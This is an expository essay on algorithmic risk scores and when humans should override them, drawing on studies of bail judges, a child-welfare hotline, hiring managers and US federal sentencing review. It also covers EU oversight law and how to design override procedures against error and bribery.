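In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. The researchers could therefore judge the decisions by a single standard, which few institutions have.

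A scoring tool added up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. Judges could override it, and did in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants the tool would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released.

A lenient judge may see more misconduct just because they release more defendants. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct that would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does matches the benchmark, whatever share of them the judge releases, so only a judge who ranks them differently can do better or worse.

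The difficulty is that some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done. Leaving them out would bias the benchmark if judges had detained the riskier ones. Angelova and colleagues filled the gap in four steps:

1. The court's shift system sent defendants to judges more or less at random, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar groups of defendants.
2. The researchers took all defendants below a given score. If a judge released almost all of them, that judge's misconduct rate was close to the true rate for the whole group, because hardly anyone was missing.
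3. They plotted every judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate for that group, drew a straight line through the points and read off the value at 100% release.
4. They repeated this for other scores, which gave a benchmark for every release rate in the data.

By this method, 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if all had been released, compared with 13.8% of those the tool recommended releasing.

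For 90% of the judges, the people they released had a higher misconduct rate than those the tool would have released at the same release rate. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Following the tool at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 instances of misconduct a year. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

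The finding that judges did worse than chance is less secure than the finding that they did worse than the tool. Under other statistical methods, the share of judges who did worse than chance ranged from 41% to 92%, while the share who did worse than the tool stayed between 87% and 98%. Cash bail also complicates the comparison with chance. Judges set a cash amount in almost half of cases, and the study counts a defendant who couldn't pay as detained, whatever the judge intended. When the researchers counted only releases without cash bail, nearly all judges still did worse than the tool, but only 8% did worse than chance. Many judges may have misjudged both who could pay and who was dangerous.

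The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it used. The difference seems to be in how they handled information the tool didn't use, such as a defence lawyer's evidence of strong local ties. The weaker judges were more easily distracted by unrelated cases. After police arrested a released defendant for a serious violent crime, these judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. The researchers say their evidence on what caused the gap is only suggestive.

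An institution would have trouble identifying the better judges from their CVs. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict performance, although former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Past results were more informative, as judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, though the estimate is imprecise. Fewer people can improve on a better rule. A machine-learning model that used the same facts as the city's simple points system outperformed 95% of judges.

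### A hotline that showed staff the wrong score

The most encouraging evidence for overrides comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some inputs, so staff had sometimes seen a wrong score.

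De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done up to December 2017. Staff had not followed the tool blindly, since they treated reports with the same displayed score differently. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these decisions, as caseworkers opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

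Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Such errors made a visible difference only among the highest scores. The tool labelled the riskiest reports "mandatory", so staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. They investigated 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, so they were more likely to reject a mistaken label but still followed most of them.

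These results are compatible with the bail study because the two studies measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether staff noticed that a score differed from what the model should have produced, but couldn't test whether staff predicted harm better than a correctly working model. Staff could still open the original records, where the missing history was visible, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. They may not have noticed that the score was wrong. Reports that deserved the mandatory label led to an investigation about equally often whatever score staff saw, as you would expect if they relied mainly on the call and the records.

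In the broken-leg example, a person knows a fact that the formula lacks. At the hotline, staff could see facts that the software had lost. Neither case requires the official to weigh the same evidence better than the rule does, and the bail study suggests that few officials do.

### Hiring managers who made exceptions

Private firms have the same problem. *Discretion in Hiring*, a working paper by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015, revised 2017), followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could override its ratings. The firms cared most about how long workers stayed, because new hires spent their first weeks in paid training and half left within about three months.

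The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate was associated with job stays about 6% to 7% shorter, whereas managers who made more exceptions should have hired better workers if they made them only when they knew something useful. At an average location, the test lengthened stays by roughly 26%, but where exceptions were one standard deviation more common, the gain was only about 9%.

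In the firms that measured output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were accepting shorter job tenure in exchange for higher productivity. The study's main weakness is that the researchers couldn't see job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer, a manager who then hired a yellow one appears to have made an exception. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared managers who worked at the same location and had similar applicants. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed only 4% longer than the yellow one, a difference that could be due to chance.

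### Racial patterns in overrides

Overrides can also shift errors from one group to another. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) brings together research from several American jurisdictions, which found that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Introducing the score therefore widened the racial gap in detention. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2019 study that identified two causes in Kentucky. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

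The tool itself may also be biased. In the bail study, its recommendations would have released white defendants more often than non-white defendants who posed the same risk. About a third of the judges produced a smaller gap than the tool did. These judges tended to be the more accurate ones, so there is little evidence from this city that judges who departed from the tool gave up accuracy for fairness. Among defendants with the same score, the less accurate judges were 1.7 percentage points more likely to release a white defendant than a non-white one, while the more accurate judges showed almost no difference.

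At the Allegheny hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the tool in a way that worsened racial disparities. After the tool was introduced, the share of reports that staff investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Since the pattern varies from place to place, a reviewer should compare override rates between groups at the same score, counting harsher and more lenient overrides separately. This comparison matters just as much in criminal sentencing and when kidneys are offered outside the ranked order.

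### What European law requires

In the European Union, designers can't always respond to this evidence by removing people from the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards.

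A system may still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs off on its output. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The EU AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, welfare, policing and the courts. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported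 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so many committed rules fall under the GDPR alone. Those that decide about goods rather than people may fall under neither law. Both laws require that a person can intervene, but leave the designer considerable freedom over how. For most systems, neither prescribes a panel, a waiting period or a list of grounds.

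### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Green argues that such laws can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining what would count as meaningful.

His first objection is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, because they follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police officers in London, for example, believed matches from a live facial recognition system about three times as often as the matches were correct. His second objection is that if everyone assumes a human will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a faulty tool that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. Northpointe, the developer of the COMPAS risk score, acknowledged that its tool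 made mistakes and told staff to override it where appropriate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges kept their discretion. If judges can't tell which scores are wrong, that discretion doesn't protect the defendant, but it still helped get the tool approved. When something goes wrong, the blame may also fall on the junior official who failed to intervene.

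Green wants governments to keep human oversight of algorithms. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had approval.

Defenders of oversight reply that the failures come from poor working conditions. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that software faults are always possible, and that the hotline staff limited the damage from one such fault because they had the records, the experience and the freedom to disagree. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Union's data protection supervisor, lists four conditions for effective oversight: the operator needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, real authority to override and intentions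 that fit the role.

The same paper shows how easily organisations fail to meet them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. The paper also reports a 2025 experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received advice from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

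That experiment is a problem for the fourth condition, because an institution can supply records and authority more easily than good intentions. On balance, the evidence supports Green's demand for proof. The hotline shows that oversight can work, but an agency that has only appointed a reviewer doesn't know whether its own oversight works. Until it has measured this, it should not count the reviewer as a reason to accept a rule with a high error rate.

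### Which grounds to allow

An override procedure can have a closed list of grounds or an open clause such as "where the circumstances justify it". The studies favour a closed list of facts that a second person can check. The following four grounds would cover both the broken leg and the hotline fault:

| Ground | What the reviewer checks | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| An input was wrong | The original record, from a source the applicant doesn't control | Staff correct the input and run the rule again |
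| The software did not follow the rule | A rerun on the saved inputs | The correct result replaces the faulty one |
| A decisive fact is missing from the rule | Independent proof of the fact and of its effect on the outcome | A human decides the case |
| The case is outside the rule's scope | The published description of what the rule covers | A human decides the case |

Overrides on the first two grounds reduce commitment value very little, because the reviewer decides only what the facts are or whether the software worked, and the rule still determines the result. If an agency mistakenly records a tenant's income as $52,000 instead of $25,000, an official can correct the figure without having the power to grant the tenant a flat. The remaining risk is that someone will pay to have a true record falsified, so the proof should come from a source outside the case, such as the tax office.

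Overrides based on a decisive fact missing from the rule are harder to limit. People who want an exception will look for a fact that seems to qualify, and they can use a published list to find one. If a doctor's letter is enough, some applicants will obtain a letter they don't deserve. The designer should therefore prefer facts that are hard to fake and state in advance how strongly they must affect the outcome. If the same fact keeps coming up, it should be added to the rule.

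An open clause is useful because nobody can list every emergency in advance, but it also invites the pleading that Milgrom described, because any story might succeed. An institution can have both a list and an open clause by letting ordinary reviewers use only the list and reserving the open clause for a more demanding procedure. Where Article 22 gives people the right to contest a decision, the institution must also consider objections that fit none of the listed grounds, even if it rejects most of them.

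### New facts or mere disagreement

A reviewer with no information beyond the rule's inputs may still think the rule gives too much weight to an old conviction or too little to a steady job. In the bail study, the stronger and weaker judges weighed the recorded facts in much the same way, so the stronger judges' advantage is unlikely to come from reweighing those facts. A simple test is to ask the official to name a fact that was missing from the rule's inputs or recorded incorrectly. An official who can't name one should instead propose a change to whoever maintains the rule. If the change is good, it will then apply to every future applicant, including those who never thought to ask for an exception.

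Requiring a new fact doesn't guarantee a good decision. The weaker bail judges also seem to have acted on information outside the tool, and most of it was noise. The official should have to explain why the fact changes the likely outcome in this case, and a second person should be able to check the explanation.

Overrides are easier to justify when the software measures only part of what the institution cares about. The hotline's score predicted whether a child would later enter foster care or be the subject of another report. Staff also had to consider what the caller had just told them and whether the agency had recently investigated the family, and the county did not expect them to follow the score every time. Such a score is advice, and an institution that wants to bind itself to a rule should first make sure the rule covers the whole decision.

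### Overrides in one direction or both

An institution can allow overrides that favour the person concerned, overrides that go against them, or both. Bribery is a reason to restrict the favourable ones. An importer will pay an inspector to skip a physical inspection, but not to add one. If inspectors could only make checks stricter, importers could not pay them to waive a required inspection. But inspectors could still demand money for not ordering an extra one, so even a power to be stricter needs a stated ground and some limit.

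Fear of blame gives cautious officials a personal reason to override towards harshness, even when no one is offering a bribe. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that a bail judge's mistakes are visible only after a lenient decision, when a released defendant commits a crime. If the judge jails a defendant who would have been harmless, nobody ever finds out.

In early 2011, Kentucky's risk score put 90% of cases in the low or moderate categories, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without cash bail. In June, a new law recommended no cash bail for both categories and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could still decide otherwise. Lenient decisions for defendants just below the high-risk line rose by 30% to 40% according to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, and by 50% according to McKay's description of that study. There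 was no change for defendants just above the line. Because the risk score itself had not changed, Albright concludes that the recommendation made leniency less risky for judges, probably because part of the blame for a bad outcome now fell on the legislature.

The designer has to decide whether lenient or harsh overrides are the greater danger. In customs, where a favour is worth thousands of dollars, lenient overrides need the stricter procedure. In bail, where most defendants have little money and one bad release may hurt a judge's career, harsh overrides need it more. Allegheny County chose a milder asymmetry. Staff could investigate a low-scoring family on their own but needed a supervisor's approval to drop a report with the mandatory label. They still dropped 34% of these reports, so approval was not much of an obstacle. Where people compete for a fixed supply, as with transplant organs,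 overrides can't be limited to one direction, because moving one patient up moves another down.

### A cap on the number of overrides

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit the number of exceptions a manager can make. A cap forces officials to save overrides for the strongest cases, much as a fixed cost does in Lohmann's model. The number of cases the rule gets wrong is a natural upper limit. If re-examining a random sample suggests that a rule gets 40 of every 1,000 cases wrong, then 100 overrides in 1,000 cases would include at least 60 mistakes, however careful the staff are.

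Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, works out a more flexible limit for a firm whose managers have both useful private information and biases. Under some conditions, the firm's best contract lets the manager hire any group of applicants whose average test score is high enough. If the average must be at least 70, the manager can hire an applicant who scored 50 by also hiring one who scored 90. The manager doesn't have to explain the exception, but gives up some freedom in choosing the other hires.

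The harm a cap does depends on who is using the overrides. The better bail judges overrode the tool as often as the others, so the same cap for everyone would have blocked good overrides along with bad ones. The institution could give a larger allowance to officials whose past overrides turned out well, but a few people with known extra powers would be obvious targets for bribery. A cap can also mean that similar applicants get different answers early and late in the period, as in the St. Louis model.

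A cap also does little to reduce the chance that a particular bribe succeeds. A corrupt official with ten overrides a year can sell all ten, probably at a higher price because they are scarce, leaving none for honest applicants. The cap limits the total damage, but someone still has to check the grounds for each override. Corrections of wrong inputs and software faults should not count towards the cap, since an applicant's right to an accurate record can't depend on how many other records were wrong that year. When officials reach the cap early, the institution should read the cases before raising it. If most of them cite the same missing fact, changing the rule will help more than raising the cap.

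## Limiting overrides to appeals: the US federal sentencing guidelines

A list of permitted grounds restrains officials only if someone checks that they follow it. The person harmed by a decision has a strong reason to check, and an appeal lets that person challenge a violation.

US federal courts have used a looser version of appeal-only review for almost four decades. A trial judge may override the sentencing guidelines without waiting for a challenge, and an appeals court reviews the override only if the defendant or the prosecution appeals. Congress and the Supreme Court have tightened and loosened this review several times, so researchers can compare how judges behaved under each standard.

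These studies mostly measure how much a sentence depends on which judge imposes it, and they rarely address bribery. Their findings are still relevant to commitment value, which depends on how far an official's choice can change the result.

### How the guidelines produce a sentence

Before the guidelines, a judge could choose any sentence within wide statutory limits, such as zero to 20 years, and appeals courts rarely interfered. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes a 1974 study in which 50 judges received identical case files. In one case, their proposed sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Some of the spread may have come from different guesses about when a parole board would release the prisoner.

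In 1984 Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines, which took effect on 1 November 1987. A judge works out the range in three steps:

1. **Offence level.** Each crime has a base level, for example 4 for trespass, 20 for robbery and 32 for kidnapping. The judge adds levels for facts such as the use of a gun or the amount of money lost, and subtracts up to three if the defendant accepts responsibility. The highest level is 43.
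2. **Criminal history.** The defendant gets three points for each earlier prison sentence of more than 13 months and two for each one between 60 days and 13 months. The total determines which of six categories applies.
3. **Range.** The level and the category meet in one of the 258 boxes of a grid. The top of the range exceeds the bottom by six months or 25%, whichever is greater.

For example, a robber whose crime had no aggravating features starts at a base level of 20, which drops to 17 for accepting responsibility. If the robber has earlier sentences of three years and 90 days, they add up to five points, which is criminal history category III. The sentencing range for level 17 and category III is 30 to 37 months.

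Until 2005, judges could sentence outside the guideline range in two ways. They could grant a departure for circumstances that the Commission had not adequately considered, but had to explain it on the record. They could also reduce the sentence of a defendant who helped prosecute someone else, but only if the prosecutor requested it. Since 2005, judges have also been able to grant a variance based on broader factors in the sentencing statute, such as the defendant's history and character.

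### The changes in appellate review

Two standards of review matter most here. Appeals judges decide the question afresh under *de novo* review, but when reviewing for abuse of discretion they uphold any reasonable decision by the trial judge, even if they would have decided differently. A doubtful exception is therefore more likely to survive review for abuse of discretion.

The Supreme Court chose the deferential standard in *Koon v. U.S.* (1996). Two Los Angeles police officers convicted over the beating of Rodney King faced a range of 70 to 87 months, and the trial judge sentenced each to 30. His reasons included that other prisoners might abuse the officers and that they would lose their careers. The appeals court reviewed the departures *de novo* and rejected all of them. The Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court should have asked only whether the judge had abused his discretion,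 and then accepted some of his reasons but not others.

In 2003, Congress was concerned about lenient sentences for child sex offences and passed the PROTECT Act, which restored *de novo* review of downward departures and limited the permitted grounds for some crimes. Downward departures fell by 5%, and average sentences for comparable defendants and crimes rose by about two months. There was no sign that judges evaded the Act by adjusting offence levels or criminal history. Because the Act also changed the permitted grounds and the reporting requirements, these effects can't be attributed to the standard of review alone.

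In *United States v. Booker* (2005) the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they required judges to raise sentences on the basis of facts no jury had found. The Court's remedy was to make the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, and appeals courts ask whether the final sentence is reasonable. Three decisions in 2007 explained what that meant:

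- *Rita* allowed appeals courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable.
- *Gall* barred them from presuming that a sentence outside it is unreasonable, and told them to review for abuse of discretion.
- *Kimbrough* let judges leave the range because they disagree with the Commission's policy, even if nothing about the case is unusual.

Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, calculates that appeals courts reversed or sent back 36% of the sentences challenged on *Booker* issues in 2006, and 26% in 2008. The fall is consistent with a more lenient standard of review, but reversal rates measure leniency only roughly, because lawyers choose which cases to appeal and may drop weak ones when their chances of winning fall.

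A better test of the standard itself is whether judges with different views sentence more alike under strict review, as they should if the prospect of that review constrains them. In *Do Standards of Review Matter?*, Fischman and Schanzenbach (2011) found that Democratic appointees were more lenient than Republican appointees, and that the difference grew significantly when review was deferential. However, judges appointed before the guidelines existed were more likely to depart from them whichever standard applied. The researchers suggest that the threat of reversal has less effect on a judge who doesn't respect the rule.

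### How far apart the judges were

Anderson and colleagues relied on the random assignment of cases, as the bail researchers did. They measured the gap between judges by comparing average sentences within the same office, counting acquittals and dismissals as zero months, and followed the same judges before and after the change. The expected gap between two typical judges fell from 17% of the average sentence (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93.

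The gap shrank less when measured in months because sentences had become longer. The study also used the sentence announced in court. Before the guidelines, parole boards decided how much of that sentence a prisoner served, and they may have evened out some of the differences. An average can also hide disagreement, since a judge who is harsh on drug crimes and lenient on fraud may have the same average as a colleague with the opposite habits.

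The U.S. Sentencing Commission's fifteen-year review cited statistical models that could explain 30% to 40% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and more than 80% afterwards. But the factors in those models came largely from the guidelines, so the increase mainly confirms that judges were following them.

To study what happened when the guidelines loosened, Yang matched more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer than the average judge did. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, the difference was 5.3 months. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), the published version, covers almost 400,000 defendants and also finds that disparities doubled.

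Yang's figures are standard deviations, while the earlier study reported the expected gap between two randomly chosen judges. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, that gap is about 1.13 standard deviations, so Yang's results correspond to gaps of roughly 2.9 and 6.0 months. The comparison with the 3.9 months of 1988–93 is approximate because the studies covered different courts and defendants.

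Weaker appellate review explains only part of the doubling. *Booker* also made the guidelines advisory instead of binding. Judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced under binding guidelines, were more likely to leave the range than judges appointed earlier. When Yang excluded cases with mandatory minimum charges, the measures of disparity fell by almost half. Large gaps persisted in later years. According to Ankney's *If You're Unlucky or Black, Your Prison Sentence Could Be 63 Percent Longer*, the Commission later found that some Philadelphia judges gave sentences 63% longer than their colleagues did for the same crimes.

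### The dispute over race

Supporters of the guidelines also hoped to reduce racial disparities, and researchers disagree about whether *Booker* increased them. In 2010, the Sentencing Commission reported that the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants in otherwise similar cases was 5.5% before *Booker* and 23.3% after the later decisions. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi 2013) responded to that report and found no increase. *Free at Last?* (Yang 2015) found that the gap widened by two months, or 4% of the average sentence.

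Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds constant. Suppose a Black man and a white man commit the same offence. The prosecutor charges the Black man with a crime that carries a 60-month minimum and the white man with one whose recommended range is 30 to 37 months. The judge gives each the lowest sentence allowed. A study that compares defendants with the same recommended sentence finds no disparity, because the judge followed the rule both times, while one that compares people arrested for the same conduct finds a gap of 30 months.

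The Commission used the first approach. Starr and Rehavi used the second, linking records from four federal agencies to follow Black and white men from arrest to sentence. In cases from 2007 to 2009, a gap of about 10% remained after they controlled for the arrest offence, criminal record and other characteristics. Prosecutors' decisions to bring charges with a mandatory minimum could explain between half and all of this gap. Prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring such charges against Black men as against white men, although differences missing from the data might justify some of those decisions.

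The example also shows how looser guidelines can widen the gap even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose the judge now wants to cut both sentences by six months. The white man's falls to 24 months, but the Black man's stays at 60 because of the statutory minimum, so the gap grows from 30 months to 36. *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (Fischman and Schanzenbach, 2012) examined four legal changes and found evidence of this effect. In general, racial disparities were smaller or little changed when judges had more freedom. They increased after the 2007 decisions, but mainly in cases where mandatory minimums were likely to apply. The Justice Roundtable's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018) criticises the Commission's model on similar grounds, and adds that some of the guidelines' own rules have an unjustified racial impact.

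The studies also differ over timing. The Commission compared averages over several years before and after *Booker*, so anything else that changed in those years could account for the difference. Starr and Rehavi looked for a sudden break in the trend right after the decision. Judges began to leave the range more often almost immediately, so if they had used their new freedom in a biased way, at least part of the effect should have appeared at once, but it did not. This test would miss a slow change, however, and Yang found larger racial gaps among judges appointed after *Booker*, who joined the courts gradually. The two findings could therefore both be correct. The evidence against mandatory minimum charges is more consistent, since all three research teams found that they contributed to the disparity.

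### How discretion moved to prosecutors

Prosecutors choose the charge, which determines the base offence level and any mandatory minimum. They had this power before 1987, but a judge could offset a harsh charge with a lenient sentence. Once the guidelines were binding, the charge largely determined the sentence. Prosecutors could almost promise a shorter sentence to defendants who pleaded guilty and a longer one to those who refused. Starr and Rehavi report that guilty pleas rose from 87% of federal convictions to 97% by 2004.

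The two sides also bargain over facts that determine the offence level, such as the quantity of drugs. Judges can reject an agreed version of the facts, but they may have no other source of information. In a 1996 survey, only 8% of judges said they looked behind plea agreements somewhat or very frequently, and 25% said they never did. That year, about three-quarters of district judges and chief probation officers said prosecutors had the most influence on the final sentence.

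Legal scholars describe discretion as hydraulic because restricting it in one place shifts it to another. Yang's 2014 article suggests that prosecutors respond to the individual judge by applying mandatory minimums selectively, possibly through superseding indictments, which replace the original charges after the court has assigned the case to a judge. A prosecutor who draws a lenient judge could then add a charge with a minimum sentence that the judge can't go below.

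The guidelines made American prosecutors' existing power to choose charges more decisive, so prosecutors, unlike the customs IT staff in Madagascar, did not need to find a new way around the reform. This power is also harder to challenge than a judge's calculation of the sentencing range, which a defendant can appeal, because courts rarely question a prosecutor's choice between two charges that the evidence supports.

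The following shares for fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September, show how much of the leniency in federal sentencing has prosecutors' support. They come from the categories in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*.

| Sentence | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Within the range | 51.5% |
| Below the range, with the prosecutor's support | 25.2% |
| Below the range, without the prosecutor's support | 18.6% |
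| Above the range | 4.8% |

Variances made up 31.2% of all sentences. Prosecutors supported more than half of the reductions, so a sentence outside the range does not always mean that the judge rejected the guidelines.

On 1 November 2025 the Commission removed most departures from its manual, although it kept, in another form, reductions for helping prosecutors. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) explains that judges had been turning from departures to variances for two decades. A 2008 decision, *Irizarry*, encouraged the shift by ruling that judges need not give advance notice of a variance, although they must for a departure. The amendment may therefore change few sentences, and the 2025 figures are too early to show any effect. But the amendment replaces the grounds for departure described in the manual with the open factors in the statute, which gives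 an appeals court less to check a judge's reasons against.

### The case against strict review

Strict review can make sentences more alike without making them better. If every judge imposed the same excessive sentence, for example, there would be no gap between judges. Unlike bail, sentencing has no agreed test of a correct result, because people disagree about how much weight to give punishment, deterrence and reform.

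The guidelines at issue in *Kimbrough* treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and many judges thought the ratio unjustified. Strict review would have forced them to apply it until Congress or the Commission changed it, which Congress did in 2010, cutting it to 18 to 1. Baron-Evans and Stith argue in *Booker Rules* that the mandatory system failed partly because the Commission faced too few checks and did not have to explain its rules properly. *Rita, Gall and Kimbrough*, a paper on the federal defenders' website, objects to "mindless uniformity" and notes that Congress had asked for flexibility as well as consistency.

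In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of judges said the advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% chose the mandatory ones. This is weak evidence for the advisory guidelines, because officials often like having discretion even if they use it badly, as most of the bail judges do. Still, a designer should care what reviewers and officials think of the rule, because Fischman and Schanzenbach's results suggest that strict review has less effect on people who reject it.

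The stronger objection is that tighter control of judges gives more power to prosecutors. Yang therefore recommends combining stronger appellate review with the abolition of mandatory minimums. An institution should likewise avoid tightening the review of one official while another can change the result earlier without giving reasons. Strict review is worth having where the rule is reasonably accurate and someone also reviews the decisions that determine its inputs.

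### Who may appeal, and who does

A strict standard has no direct effect on a decision that nobody challenges. Suppose people appeal a share *a* of improper exceptions, and the reviewer overturns a share *r* of those. An improper exception then survives with probability

*q* = 1 − *ar*

This is the same *q* as in the bribery condition. If people challenge half of the improper exceptions and the reviewer overturns 80% of those, *q* is 0.6. If they challenge only 2%, *q* is about 0.98, and a stricter reviewer would barely change it. Corrections depend on appeals in the same way, because a reviewer can't fix an error that nobody reports. The threat of review may still make officials more careful, but it is weak if appeals are rare.

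In federal sentencing, defendants usually challenge harsh sentences and the government challenges lenient ones. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics* records 2,815 decided appeals by defendants against their original sentences. Appeals courts reversed in 8.1% of these cases, reversed in part in another 1.5%, and sent the case back without a reversal in 1.6%. They decided only 14 such appeals by the government, which won 11 outright. This high success rate probably reflects careful selection, since a senior Justice Department official must approve each government appeal.

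In the same year, judges gave 12,282 sentences below the range without the prosecutor's support, or almost 900 for each government appeal. Most of those reductions were probably lawful, since the guidelines are advisory. But an institution worried about favours should not expect many challenges to lenient decisions. An importer who has paid for an exception will not appeal it, and rival importers may never hear about it. The designer should therefore give someone outside the deciding office the right to challenge favourable exceptions, access to every file, and a duty to examine a random sample.

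Defendants may also sign away their right to appeal. More than 90% of cases end in plea deals, and most of those deals include an appeal waiver, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Expands Exceptions to Plea-Deal Appeal Waivers*. Munson Hunter signed a waiver when pleading guilty to a wire fraud charge. The judge later imposed 51 months in prison and ordered Hunter to take any mental-health medication prescribed after release. Hunter tried to appeal the medication order, but the appeals court dismissed the case because of the waiver.

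In *Hunter v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts may not enforce an appeal waiver where this would cause a miscarriage of justice, such as a sentence above the legal maximum or one based on race. The exception is narrow, and defendants who sign waivers still lose the right to appeal ordinary mistakes in applying sentencing law. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that the Court had no authority to supervise how lower courts enforce valid plea agreements.

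Hunter signed before knowing the sentence, so the waiver covered errors that had not yet happened. Waivers save time and give the prosecution something to bargain for, but they leave mistakes uncorrected. An institution that wants to correct these mistakes should not let anyone waive a challenge to a wrong input or calculation.

### Choosing the standard of review

A single standard for every question would be either too strict or too weak. The federal courts already distinguish between questions. Even when they reviewed departures strictly, they mostly left a judge's findings of fact alone unless there was a clear error. A designer could divide the questions as follows:

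| Question | Standard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff calculate the rule's result correctly? | Decide afresh | There is one right answer, and the reviewer has the same inputs. |
| Do the regulations allow this ground? | Decide afresh | Otherwise each office could develop its own list of exceptions. |
| Is the fact behind the exception true? | Accept the finding unless it is clearly wrong, but require independent proof | The first official may have met the witnesses, but could also have taken a bribe. |
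| Does the fact justify an exception this large? | Defer up to a published limit, then decide afresh | Small disagreements are not worth an appeal, but large favours attract bribes. |

The third question is the most vulnerable to corruption, so the table requires independent proof for it. A bribed official would rather invent a fact than misread the regulations, because a deferential reviewer will usually accept the invented fact.

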